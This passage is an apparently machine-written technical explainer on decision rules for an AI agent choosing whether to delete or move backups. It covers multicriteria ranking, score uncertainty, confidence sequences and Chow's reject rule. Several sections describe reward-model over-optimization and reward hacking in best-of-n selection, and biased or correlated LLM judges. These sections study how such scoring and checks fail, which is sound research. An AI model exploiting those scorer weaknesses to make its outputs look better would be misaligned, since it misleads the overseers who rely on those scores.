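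Suppose the task has a weight of 0.4 and the other criteria 0.2 each. A beats B by 2 points on the task and 4 on cost, so the preference for A over B is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. B beats A by 8 points on reversibility and 3 on authority, so the preference for B over A is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.32. A candidate's positive flow is the average preference for it over the others, and its negative flow is the average preference for the others over it.

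| Action | Positive flow | Negative flow | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.38 | −0.12 |

PROMETHEE II, the version that gives a complete ranking, sorts the candidates by net flow, so B ranks first. The method needs no normalization, because designers can set the thresholds in gigabytes or dollars. The cap on large gaps prevents one extreme score from dominating the result, but this may be a drawback for safety. B's 8-point lead on reversibility counts no more than a 5-point lead would, although it could determine whether the payroll is lost.

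An agent that can do irreversible damage should probably first reject candidates that fall below minimum standards for reversibility and authority, then rank the rest by a weighted sum of their scores. The minimums prevent high scores on other criteria from offsetting the most serious risks, and the weighted sum still uses all the scores of the remaining candidates.

### Uncertain scores

All of these rules treat the scores as exact, but a judge might give B a 7 for the task today and an 8 tomorrow. With equal weights, B leads C by 0.25 points. Suppose every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 1. The average of four scores then has a standard error of 0.5, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. B's lead is only 0.35 times that, so the probability that B is truly ahead is about 0.64, assuming that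 nothing else favors either action. The lead the system should require before it acts depends on the harm a mistake would cause.

Errors are often correlated, which can make the comparison more or less reliable. If the judge is too generous to both candidates on the same criteria, much of the error cancels. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors for B and C raises the probability to 0.76. But if the judge likes B overall and so overrates it on every criterion, the errors add up. A correlation of 0.5 among each candidate's own four errors lowers the probability to 0.59.

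A fixed order of priority is especially sensitive to such errors. C's one-point lead for authority decides the whole comparison, yet there is about a 24% chance that the true order is reversed. If the minimum standard for reversibility is 8, B passes with an estimated score of 9, but there is a 16% chance that its true value is below 8. The designers can require a high probability that a candidate meets the minimum, rather than relying on its estimated score alone.

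Ranking the candidates separately for each posterior sample preserves the correlations between errors, because a sample's errors affect all its scores. Cebesoy and colleagues do something similar with samples from a Bayesian network and report the probability of each rank instead of a single ranking.

### Unknown weights

The weights can be harder to settle than the scores. Managers may agree that reversibility matters without being able to say whether its weight should be 0.1 or 0.3. One check is to rank the candidates again with different weights, as Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) do for ten simulated AI tools that a hospital might buy.

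Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma and colleagues introduced in 1998, does this systematically. It draws thousands of sets of weights at random, ranks the candidates with each set, and reports how often each candidate takes each place. If every set of weights that adds up to 1 is equally likely, a weighted sum gives these results for the disk agent:

| Action | First | Second | Third |
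|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 16% | 61% |
| B | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| C | 31% | 48% | 21% |

A ranks first with the task-heavy weights but last under most others, so deleting the backups is right only if the designers are confident in those priorities. SMAA can also draw the scores at random from their error distributions, so that the results reflect uncertainty about both the weights and the scores.

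The percentages depend on the assumption that all weights are equally likely, and they do not measure how likely each action is to be right. The assumption is less neutral than it looks, because if someone split cost into "storage fees" and "transfer fees", the random weights would give cost twice as much influence on average.

### Leaving options unranked

Designers who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on some comparisons. Suppose they agree only that the task matters at least as much as cost, and reversibility at least as much as authority. B then beats C under every set of weights that fits these comparisons, except for a tie at one extreme, so the agent can drop C. A and B remain unranked, because A wins if the task has nearly all the weight and B wins if the weights are equal.

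PROMETHEE I, the partial version of the method, leaves options unranked for a different reason. It places one candidate above another only if the first has no lower a positive flow and no higher a negative flow. In the example above, A has a higher positive flow than B but also a higher negative flow, so the method does not rank them against each other. Both rank above C. PROMETHEE II would rank B slightly above A, without showing that the two flows favor different candidates.

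Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI systems need such incomplete preferences because people have them. People who label training data for reward models usually have to pick one of two answers. If they cannot compare the two, they may pick differently on another day. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system that assumes complete preferences will treat these reversals as irrational. They also connect this to when a system should let people decide.

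An unranked pair is different from a tie. Making A one dollar cheaper would settle an exact tie between A and B, but it would not settle a choice in which the managers cannot weigh a risk to the payroll against the need for space. More precise scores would not help either, so the agent should ask the managers which consideration matters more.

The main objection is that the agent has to act eventually, and incomplete preferences can lead it to make trades that each look acceptable but together leave it worse off. It might give up B for A, since it ranks neither higher, and then give up A for a slightly more expensive version of B. It can avoid this by remembering the options it has turned down and never accepting one that is worse than any of them.

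### Why the top scorer is often overrated

Choosing the candidate with the highest score favors both good candidates and those the judge overrated. Suppose three candidates are equally good and their average scores have independent errors with a standard error of 0.5. The highest score will overstate that candidate's true quality by 0.42 points on average. With 100 candidates, the average overstatement is 1.25 points. The system will therefore be overconfident if it compares the winning score with a fixed threshold without correcting for the number of candidates.

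Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the correction. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, the expected true quality of a candidate with score s is

mean quality + (s − mean quality) × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose true quality averages 6.5 across candidates, and both quality and error have a standard deviation of 0.5. A candidate's expected quality is then halfway between that average and its score, so B's score of 7.25 implies an expected quality of 6.88, and C's score of 7 implies 6.75. B still leads C, but by half as much. If B's error had a standard deviation of 1 because the judge had seen few cases like it, B's expected quality would fall to 6.65, and C would be the better choice. This is a good reason to subtract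 a penalty from uncertain scores.

In the simple case where every candidate has the same amount of error, picking the top scorer from a longer list still improves true quality, but by less than the scores suggest. In experiments, however, true quality starts to fall once the list grows past some point.

### Over-optimization in best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection generates n answers to a request and returns the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured its effects with a large reward model in the role of the true judge. They used its verdicts to train smaller reward models, selected answers with the smaller models, and checked the winners with the large one. True quality rose at first, then fell. The results fit the curve

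R = d(α − βd), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

where R is the gain in true quality over an unselected answer, and α and β are constants that depend on the scorer. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this form using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with 60,000. Because d grows slowly, from 2.4 to 3.2 over that range, a system with a good scorer can consider many candidates before the decline begins. With a poor scorer, it begins much sooner.

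Accuracy can fall sharply when a reward model chooses from too many candidates. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a small reward model to choose among answers from a language model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The larger pool of candidates contained more unusual answers, and the reward model gave some of them high scores for the wrong reasons.

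Their remedy is to train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. A large prediction error means an answer is unusual, so the system subtracts a multiple of the error from the answer's score. With this penalty, accuracy with 512 candidates was 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on the harder tasks. Accuracy on the harder tasks was higher, at 22.1%, when the system ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer. Using the reward model therefore lowered accuracy on those tasks, and the penalty recovered only part of the loss.

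More training data improves the scorer, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over that range. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but both imply that each further improvement needs many times more data. The comparisons came from a large reward model, so the result may not carry over exactly to human judgments.

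The fault is in the scorer rather than the selection method. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) includes a proof that best-of-n selection is optimal if the scorer ranks every pair of answers correctly. An agent that compares three actions also uses far fewer candidates than the most extreme of these experiments. The risk grows if the agent's designers respond to uncertainty by generating hundreds more candidates without improving the scorer.

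### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should expose an overrated candidate. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways to combine the scores of five models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models give deleting the backups a 9 and the fifth gives it a 1, while all five give moving them a 7. Deletion wins on the average, 7.4 to 7, but loses on the lowest score, 1 to 7. It also loses, 2.3 to 7, if the system subtracts half the variance from the average.

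Coste and colleagues selected from up to 12,500 answers. The ensembles improved the final result over single models by up to about 30%, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. With the wrong labels, quality still declined when scores were averaged, but not under the other two rules.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using human preference data. They trained reward models from five separately pretrained language models and compared ensembles of these with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model. They used a larger reward model to judge the results. For summaries of online posts, those chosen by best-of-n selection with a single reward model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time. The figure rose to 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for the one with separate pretraining. Averaging the ensemble's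 scores worked about as well as combining them with more cautious rules.

Pretraining each ensemble member separately is too expensive for most developers, so they adapt one existing model. The ensembles that need the least computation add several output layers to one shared network. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles of low-rank adapters, which change more of the network, protected better against over-optimization in an earlier comparison.

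Even the separately pretrained models shared faults. Eisenstein and colleagues used the ensembles to train language models, which puts more pressure on the scorer than choosing among 64 answers does. After training, about half of one assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and became short and vague when it rewarded factual accuracy. All the members scored these changes favorably, so the problem could not be detected from disagreement between them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that other methods that do not measure distance from the training data, such as Monte Carlo dropout, may fail in the same way.

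Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why adding more judges has limited value. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their average score is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, using four judges reduces the variance to 0.625σ², the same as using 1.6 independent judges. Adding more judges cannot reduce it below 0.5σ². In one test with real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

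They also prove that the scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge adds 2 points to any action with a long justification, the scores are the same as if those actions were really 2 points better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a record of whether people later needed the deleted files.

Their comparison of six aggregation rules used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. None of the rules selected reliably better answers than the plain average. The average picked a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The test is limited because the language model that wrote the answers was very weak, but it gives no reason to expect a more sophisticated formula to improve the choices of a panel of similar judges. Designers would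 probably gain more from adding a different kind of check, such as a test that restores a file.

### How reliable language models are as judges

Language models used as judges often agree with people on average, but this can overstate how well they choose among answers to the same request. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 requests from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only at 0.27 among answers to the same request. Much of the overall agreement came from recognizing which requests led to better answers, which does not help with choosing between answers to one request.

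Selecting the output the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have, partly because the judge used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs were tied. A disk agent with such a judge would often have to choose between B and C at random.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly reduced the ties. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, it raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. That test included 500 very easy pairs, which inflated both figures, and direct comparison helped less consistently when there were four answers to choose from. It also takes more work, because comparing every pair requires 3 comparisons for three candidates but 45 for ten. The judge was 94% accurate on pairs with the largest differences in quality but only 66% accurate on those with the smallest, where an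 agent most needs help.

Judges also respond to features unrelated to quality. They tend to favor long answers, answers in a particular position and answers from their own model. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites a study of 12 judges and more than 100,000 evaluations in which the preference for a position was stable rather than random and differed between models. Averaging repeated evaluations in the same order would therefore not remove this preference, but averaging evaluations in both orders would remove much of it.

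Rubrics do not eliminate these biases, and they add some of their own. The same paper describes "rubric interference", in which a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria it scores at the same time. A low score for reversibility might lower B's score for authority, although the agent's permissions are the same. Scoring each criterion in a separate request avoids this but requires more requests. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that verdicts also change when someone rewords a rubric without changing its meaning. For code, which is close to what a disk agent produces, *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found considerable randomness and inconsistent verdicts between models.

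Different language models on a panel can make the same mistakes, as reward models in an ensemble can. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided only as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 test items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Stronger models may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If all nine judges favor deleting the backups, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be.

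## Repeating the evaluation until the answer settles

A single evaluation's result depends partly on chance, because posterior samples differ and a judge's scores vary from day to day. Repeating the evaluation averages out this variation. Suppose each round ends with a vote to delete the backups or move them. A fixed number of rounds would be too many for clear cases and too few for close ones, so the agent needs a rule for when to stop.

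### Wald's sequential test

The standard stopping rule comes from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After every observation, the test calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The test stops when the ratio is high enough or low enough.

A vote is "right" if it goes to the action that would win after unlimited rounds. If 70% of votes are right, each vote has a 70% chance of going to moving when moving would win, and a 30% chance when deleting would win. Each vote for moving therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each vote for deleting divides it by the same number.

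Let α be the accepted chance of choosing moving when deleting would win, and β the accepted chance of the opposite error. According to *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a course page on the method, the test chooses moving when

ratio ≥ (1 − β)/α

and deleting when

ratio ≤ β/(1 − α)

With both error rates at 5%, these limits are 19 and 1/19. Opposite votes cancel, so the ratio depends only on the lead. A lead of three votes gives a ratio of 12.7 and a lead of four gives 29.6, so the test stops at a lead of four.

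Because 29.6 is well past the limit of 19, the actual error rate is 3.3%. The test needs 9.3 votes on average, whereas a simple majority vote of fixed size would need 19 for the same error rate. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. But about one case in 20 is still undecided after 20 votes, so a practical system needs a maximum number of votes.

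The result depends on the assumption that 70% of votes are right. If the true figure is 55%, a test that stops at a lead of four will choose the wrong action 31% of the time.

Wald's test also differs from the 90% threshold in the original backup example, because it checks which option has more support, not whether that support reaches a required share. Moving the backups won 14 of 20 rounds in that example, which fell short of the threshold. Wald's test would have stopped before the twentieth round, because the lead must have passed four on its way to eight. If moving's long-run share is 70%, further rounds can establish that it has more support than deleting, but they will bring its tally closer to 70%, not to 90%.

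### Why repeated checks break an ordinary confidence interval

A designer who does not know how often votes are right could calculate a confidence interval for the share of votes for moving, and stop once the interval excludes 50%. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true share about 95% of the time only if the designer fixes the number of rounds in advance.

Suppose the true vote is evenly split, so neither action should win. Each check has about a 5% chance of wrongly excluding 50%. An agent that stops at the first interval excluding 50% has another chance to be wrong at every check. With equally spaced checks, the chance of a false result is about 14% after five checks, 19% after ten and 37% after 100. It approaches 100% if the agent keeps checking indefinitely.

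A confidence sequence avoids this problem by giving an interval for each round, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The agent can therefore check the interval after every round and stop at any point. The method builds on a result Wald proved in 1945: if a hypothesis is true, the chance that the likelihood ratio against it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α, however many observations there are. When α is 5%, the limit on the ratio is 20.

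The calculation resembles a bet. To test the hypothesis that moving's true share of the votes is 50%, a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets as if the share were 70%. Each vote for moving multiplies the money by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each vote for deleting multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the true share is 50%, the bet is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore good evidence that the share is not 50%.

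Suppose moving has won 15 of 20 rounds. The ordinary interval runs from 56% to 94%, which excludes 50%. But the gambler has only $12.10, so 50% remains possible unless the total passed $20 earlier. With 16 wins, the gambler has $28.20, which rules out 50%. A full confidence sequence applies such a bet to every possible share and keeps the shares not yet ruled out. It needs more votes than Wald's test because it does not assume that the true share is either 30% or 70%.

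### RTNet: accumulating evidence from posterior samples

Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, combined a Bayesian neural network with a stopping threshold. They wanted a better model of human vision, since people take longer over difficult images while ordinary image networks do the same amount of computation for every image. RTNet works as follows:

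1. It draws one set of weights from an approximate posterior, which the team fitted by variational inference.
2. It classifies the image with those weights and gives each possible answer a score.
3. It adds each score to a running total for that answer.
4. If one total has reached the threshold, RTNet gives that answer. Otherwise, it draws new weights and classifies the same image again.

The number of rounds represents the response time, and the gap between the two highest totals represents confidence.

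In early versions, the researchers trained an ordinary network and added the same amount of random noise to every weight, rather than sampling the weights from a learned posterior. This disturbed some weights too much and others too little, and accumulating evidence often did not improve accuracy. Training a Bayesian neural network gave each weight a suitable amount of variation.

The team compared 60 trained copies of RTNet with 60 people, who each identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 in 960 trials. The images had either low or high visual noise, and the instructions emphasized either speed or accuracy. In place of these instructions, RTNet had a threshold of 3 for speed and 6 for accuracy. It used 6.5 rounds on average and up to 35.

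All 60 people and 58 of the 60 copies of RTNet took longer on difficult images. Both groups also took longer when they were wrong than when they were right. A designer could therefore treat an unusually long evaluation as a sign that the system should defer. The team adjusted the image noise and the thresholds to make the overall accuracy of people and RTNet agree, so that agreement is not a finding.

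Extra rounds improved accuracy very little. Raising the threshold from 3 to 6 increased accuracy by 1.04 percentage points on easy images and 1.24 points on difficult ones, and 18 of the 60 copies showed no gain on the difficult images. One likely reason is that RTNet classifies the same noisy image in every round. New weights can even out the network's own variability but can't restore details hidden by the noise.

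RTNet's stopping rule would also need changes before an agent could use it. RTNet stops when one total reaches the threshold, even if the runner-up is close behind. With a threshold of 6, the disk agent would move the backups if moving had 6.0 and deleting had 5.9. Rafiei and colleagues acknowledge that such a choice is essentially a guess. Wald's test would continue here because it requires a lead. RTNet also always gives an answer eventually, so it cannot hand a decision over.

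*Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways of calculating confidence, using RTNet and data from the same 60 people. The gap between the raw totals of the two leading answers best matched people's own confidence ratings, while the estimated probability that the chosen answer was correct matched them worst. But Shekhar and colleagues suggest that entropy, or the highest probability after converting the scores to probabilities, may be better than the raw gap for judging the network itself, because they use the scores of all the answers, not only the top two.

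Their results also show a risk in using raw totals. Totals grow with every round, so the gap between them can grow simply because the system has run longer. With the best-matching method, RTNet's average confidence on a four-point scale rose from 3.16 at the lower threshold to 3.58 at the higher one, although accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. People's confidence hardly changed, at 3.31 and 3.33, but Shekhar and colleagues point out that earlier studies found higher confidence when people focused on accuracy.

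A network can also learn when to stop. *RTify* (Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) adds a trained module to a recurrent network, which processes an input over many steps and carries information from one step to the next. The module converts the network's internal state into evidence and stops once the total passes a learned threshold. One version learned from human response times. Another learned from a penalty on computing time instead, and its response times on a task with moving dots were still similar to people's. Such a penalty is a simple way for a designer to discourage waiting.

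### Stopping rules with a guarantee

RTNet's thresholds do not limit how often it stops too early. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, solve this by calculating a confidence sequence for each predictive probability. Every new posterior sample updates the sequence's lower and upper bounds, and the system stops when they are good enough for its purpose.

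| What the system needs | When it stops |
|---|---|
| The most probable outcome | The leader's lower bound is above every other outcome's upper bound |
| All the probabilities | Every estimate is within a chosen distance of both its bounds |
| Whether any outcome reaches a given probability | One lower bound reaches that level, or all the upper bounds are below it |

Denoodt and Hess prove that, if a rule stops the sampling, the result has at least a 95% chance of agreeing with the average over unlimited posterior samples. If the system reaches its maximum number of samples first, this guarantee does not apply, and under the first rule the system abstains.

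The number of samples needed depends heavily on what the system has to establish. In the backup example, the five samples have a mean of 0.244 and a standard deviation of 0.236. If further samples vary in the same way, about four should be enough, by an ordinary calculation, to show that the folder is probably unneeded, since 0.244 is far below 0.5. But for the less important folder, the choice between deleting and moving depends on whether the chance that it is needed is below 0.2, and establishing that the mean is above 0.2 would take about 110 samples. A confidence sequence would need more samples in both cases.

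If the mean were exactly 0.2, the agent might never finish, but the choice would hardly matter. At 0.21, deleting the less important folder scores 5.8 and moving it scores 6, so a wrong choice loses only 0.2 points. An agent that samples until it is certain will use most of its computation on the comparisons that affect the outcome least. A maximum number of samples prevents this, and reaching it isn't always a reason to call a person.

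Denoodt and Hess tested only the rule for finding the most probable outcome. In a simulation with 500 cases, 65% were easy, with a leading probability of 0.75, and the rest were close, with probabilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10. The leading outcome was correct in every case, but about a fifth of the cases were still unresolved after 400 samples.

They then used 1,000 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They took an ordinary trained network and put a Laplace approximation over all its weights. For reference, they used the average of 1,000 separate posterior samples instead of the exact average. The repeated evaluation used at most 200 samples per image.

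The adaptive method agreed with the reference on 99.8% of the images and used 48.6 samples on average. With a fixed number of samples per image, at least 136 were needed to reach the same agreement. At least a quarter of the images needed only 16 samples, which is when the system first checked the rule. The adaptive method took 0.253 seconds per image, including calculating the bounds, compared with 0.566 seconds for 136 samples.

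About 10% of the images, roughly 100, remained unresolved after 200 samples, and the experiment recorded the leading class for these anyway. Two of them disagreed with the reference, while all the resolved images agreed with it. "Unresolved" therefore meant that two or more classes had almost equal probability, not that the leading class usually disagreed with the reference.

The guarantee may not be worth the extra time if a developer mainly wants a fast classifier. Using a fixed 30 samples took half as long as the adaptive method and still agreed with the reference on 98.4% of the images. The adaptive method is more useful when the system has to identify which of its answers depend on the random samples drawn.

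### More computation is not more evidence

An answer can agree with the reference and still be wrong. The original CIFAR-100 network was 79.26% accurate. Suppose the Bayesian version is about equally accurate on the 1,000 test images. Even if every unresolved image were one of its errors, about half of its errors would be among the resolved images. At least one resolved answer in nine would then be wrong, despite passing a test with a 95% guarantee.

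The error in an estimated probability has two parts:

estimate − truth = (estimate − model's average) + (model's average − truth)

The first part is sampling error, which shrinks with more posterior samples. In the backup example, it is typically 0.105 with five samples, 0.024 with 100 and 0.002 with 10,000. The second part is the model's own error, which more samples don't change. They only give a more precise estimate of the model's prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong.

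The model's error may be largest when the samples settle fastest. For the folder under a legal hold, all the networks gave the same wrong estimate. With no sampling error, any stopping rule would end the evaluation as early as it could. A system that measured safety only by how quickly its answer settled would rate this as one of its safest decisions.

If all the samples share an error, correcting it takes new evidence or an independent check, such as a program that looks for active holds. A second opinion from a different model may not be independent enough, as the panel of nine judges showed.

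Counting repeated computation as new evidence can make an agent dangerously confident. In the earlier example, the access log lowered the chance that someone needs the backups from 20% to 10%. If the agent rereads the log and applies Bayes' rule again, as though it had found a second log, the chance falls to 4.7%. It falls to 2.1% after a third reading and 1.0% after a fourth. Deleting the backups is the best action when the chance is below 2%, so the agent would delete them after the fourth reading.

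An agent can prevent this by recording where each piece of evidence came from and using each source only once. If two sources are related, such as an access log and a report that a program compiled from it, only the new information in the second should change the probability further.

More computation can still correct some real errors if the agent has not yet used all its evidence. For example, it may have read in one document that nobody opened the folder for 90 days, and in another that the auditors visit twice a year. It could reason from these facts, without new information, that the auditors might still need the folder. Drawing more posterior samples rarely helps with this, but a language model might make the connection if it reasons for longer.

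### Stopping when a language model's answers agree

A system can generate answers from a language model one at a time and stop as soon as they agree well enough. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) proposed a method for this called Adaptive-Consistency. After each answer, it estimates the probability that the most common answer so far would remain the most common with unlimited answers, and it stops when that probability reaches a threshold such as 95%.

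With two possible answers and no initial preference between them, a score of 3–0 gives a probability of 93.8%, and the system continues. At 4–0, the probability is 96.9%, and the system stops. At 5–1, the probability is 93.8% again, so a lead of four is no longer enough to stop. This differs from Wald's test because the method does not assume that a fixed share of answers is right.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the method on 17 sets of reasoning and programming tasks. It needed up to 7.9 times fewer answers than generating a fixed number for each question, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Early stopping therefore saves a lot of computation on questions where most of the model's answers agree.

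But voting also makes a wrong answer more likely to win if the model already favors it. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of answering that nobody needs the backups, when in fact somebody does. If the agent samples until one answer leads by four, it reaches the wrong conclusion 99.6% of the time, after an average of only 6.6 answers.

The system also has to generate each answer separately. If the model can see its earlier answers, it may repeat them for consistency, and four matching answers may then contain little more information than one.

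### Rounds of criticism and revision

In self-revision, the model criticizes its earlier answer, writes a new version and may repeat the process several times. This can uncover a mistake, but it can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Let a be the share of answers that are right before a round of revision. If the model corrects a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones, the new accuracy is

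a + (1 − a)f − ab

Suppose that in each round of revision the model corrects 30% of its wrong answers (f) and makes 10% of its right ones wrong (b). If it starts at 60% accuracy, one round raises it to 66%. If it starts at 80%, one round lowers it to 78%. If the rates stay the same, accuracy moves toward f/(f + b), or 75%, from any starting point. Revision is therefore most likely to lower accuracy on tasks that the model already does well.

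In an early test reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-revision and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the true answers to stop the revision as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Current models are much stronger, so the exact figures probably no longer apply, but the comparison shows how much accuracy depends on knowing when to stop revising.

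A reliable outside check can supply that knowledge. Suppose the disk agent writes a script to move the backups, then restores a sample file to test it. If the agent revises the script only when the test fails, it can't break a script that has passed. The test may miss some faults, but it provides evidence independent of the model's own opinion of the script.

Some errors persist because the model does not start checking for them. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same errors either into a model's own answer or into the user's message. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, so the models were much worse at correcting an error when it appeared in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently correct many of the errors, so in these cases more computation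 helped without new evidence.

Training in step-by-step reasoning may make such corrections more common. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately than ordinary models, and that their calibration improved as they reasoned. Ordinary models did not show the same improvement. The researchers attributed the reasoning models' gains to behaviors such as considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps.

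Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. On some of these tasks, Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant details in the question the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better but relied too much on familiar ways of framing a problem. Because the researchers chose tasks to expose such failures, the results do not show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use.

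A system that revises an answer many times and keeps the highest-scoring version uses a form of best-of-n selection, so a long series of revisions carries the same risk of over-optimization.

For the disk agent, criticism is most useful when it identifies something to check. For example, if the criticism is that the folder's owner may have left the company, the agent can look in the staff directory to find out who took over the work. But the model can answer a general question like "Is deletion really safe?" only from the information it already had.

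## Setting the confidence threshold

The 90% threshold in the original backup example was arbitrary. The right level depends on how much harm a wrong action does compared with deferring, and designers can calculate it if they can quantify both harms.

### Chow's rule

Suppose the disk agent can delete a folder, keep it or ask its owner, who always knows whether anyone needs it. Deleting a needed folder costs 100 points. Asking costs 5, because it takes up the owner's time and holds up the work. If p is the chance that someone needs the folder, deleting it has an expected loss of 100p, so deletion is better than asking only if

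100p < 5, or p < 0.05

At a predictive probability of 0.244, deletion would lose 24.4 points on average, so the agent should ask.

Suppose also that keeping a folder nobody needs loses 20 points. Keeping has an expected loss of 20(1 − p), which is below 5 only if p is above 0.75. The agent should therefore delete the folder if the chance that it is needed is below 5%, keep it if the chance is above 75%, and ask in between. A single confidence threshold of 90% would be wrong for both actions. It would allow deletion at a 10% chance of need, where the expected loss is 10, and make the agent ask at an 80% chance of need, where keeping the folder has an expected loss of only 4.

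Chow's 1970 rule covers the simpler case in which every wrong answer costs 1 and every deferral costs c. The most likely answer has an expected loss equal to its chance of being wrong, so the system should answer if

highest predictive probability > 1 − c

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, which also covers the disk agent. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and gives it only if that loss is below the loss from deferring.

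The probabilities don't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that they only need to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If c is 0.2, for example, the system will answer at a confidence of either 0.88 or 0.96.

The cost of deferring can also differ from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in a form that allows for this. If the owner is on holiday and asking costs 10 points, the agent should delete the folder when the chance that it will be needed is below 10%, keep it when the chance is above 50%, and ask in between. Once asking costs more than about 16.7 points, the agent should never ask, and should delete the folder if the chance is below one in six and keep it otherwise.

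### The value of finding out more

For a single choice, only the mean of the posterior samples matters. The five samples 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.60 have a mean of 0.244, so the agent asks the owner.

Disagreement between the networks matters if the agent can learn more before it chooses. Suppose one of the five sampled networks is right, each with equal probability, and some piece of evidence would reveal which. If the first is right, the agent deletes the folder and expects to lose 2 points. If the second is right, the expected loss is 5 whether it deletes or asks. If any of the other three is right, the agent asks and loses 5. The average loss is (2 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5)/5 = 4.4, compared with 5 for asking straight away, so the evidence is worth 0.6 points. If all five networks output 0.244, the agent would ask no matter which was right, so the evidence would be worth nothing.

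In general, the value of information is

lowest average loss from one choice − average of the lowest loss under each network

Evidence that doesn't fully identify the right network is worth at most this much, and sometimes nothing. Suppose an old report would show only whether the right network is one of the three low ones or one of the two high ones, which would remove about 95% of the variance between the samples. The three low samples average 0.057, still above 0.05, so the agent would ask the owner either way.

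Evidence can also be useful when the agent is confident enough to act. Suppose four networks estimate a 1% chance of need and the fifth estimates 11%. The mean is 3%, so under Chow's rule the agent deletes, with an expected loss of 3 points. If the agent could first find out which network was right, it would delete in four cases and ask in the fifth, for an average loss of 1.8 points. A check is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 1.2 points of loss, even though the agent is 97% confident.

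The agent should choose whichever of these has the lowest total:

- **Act:** the expected loss of the best action available now.
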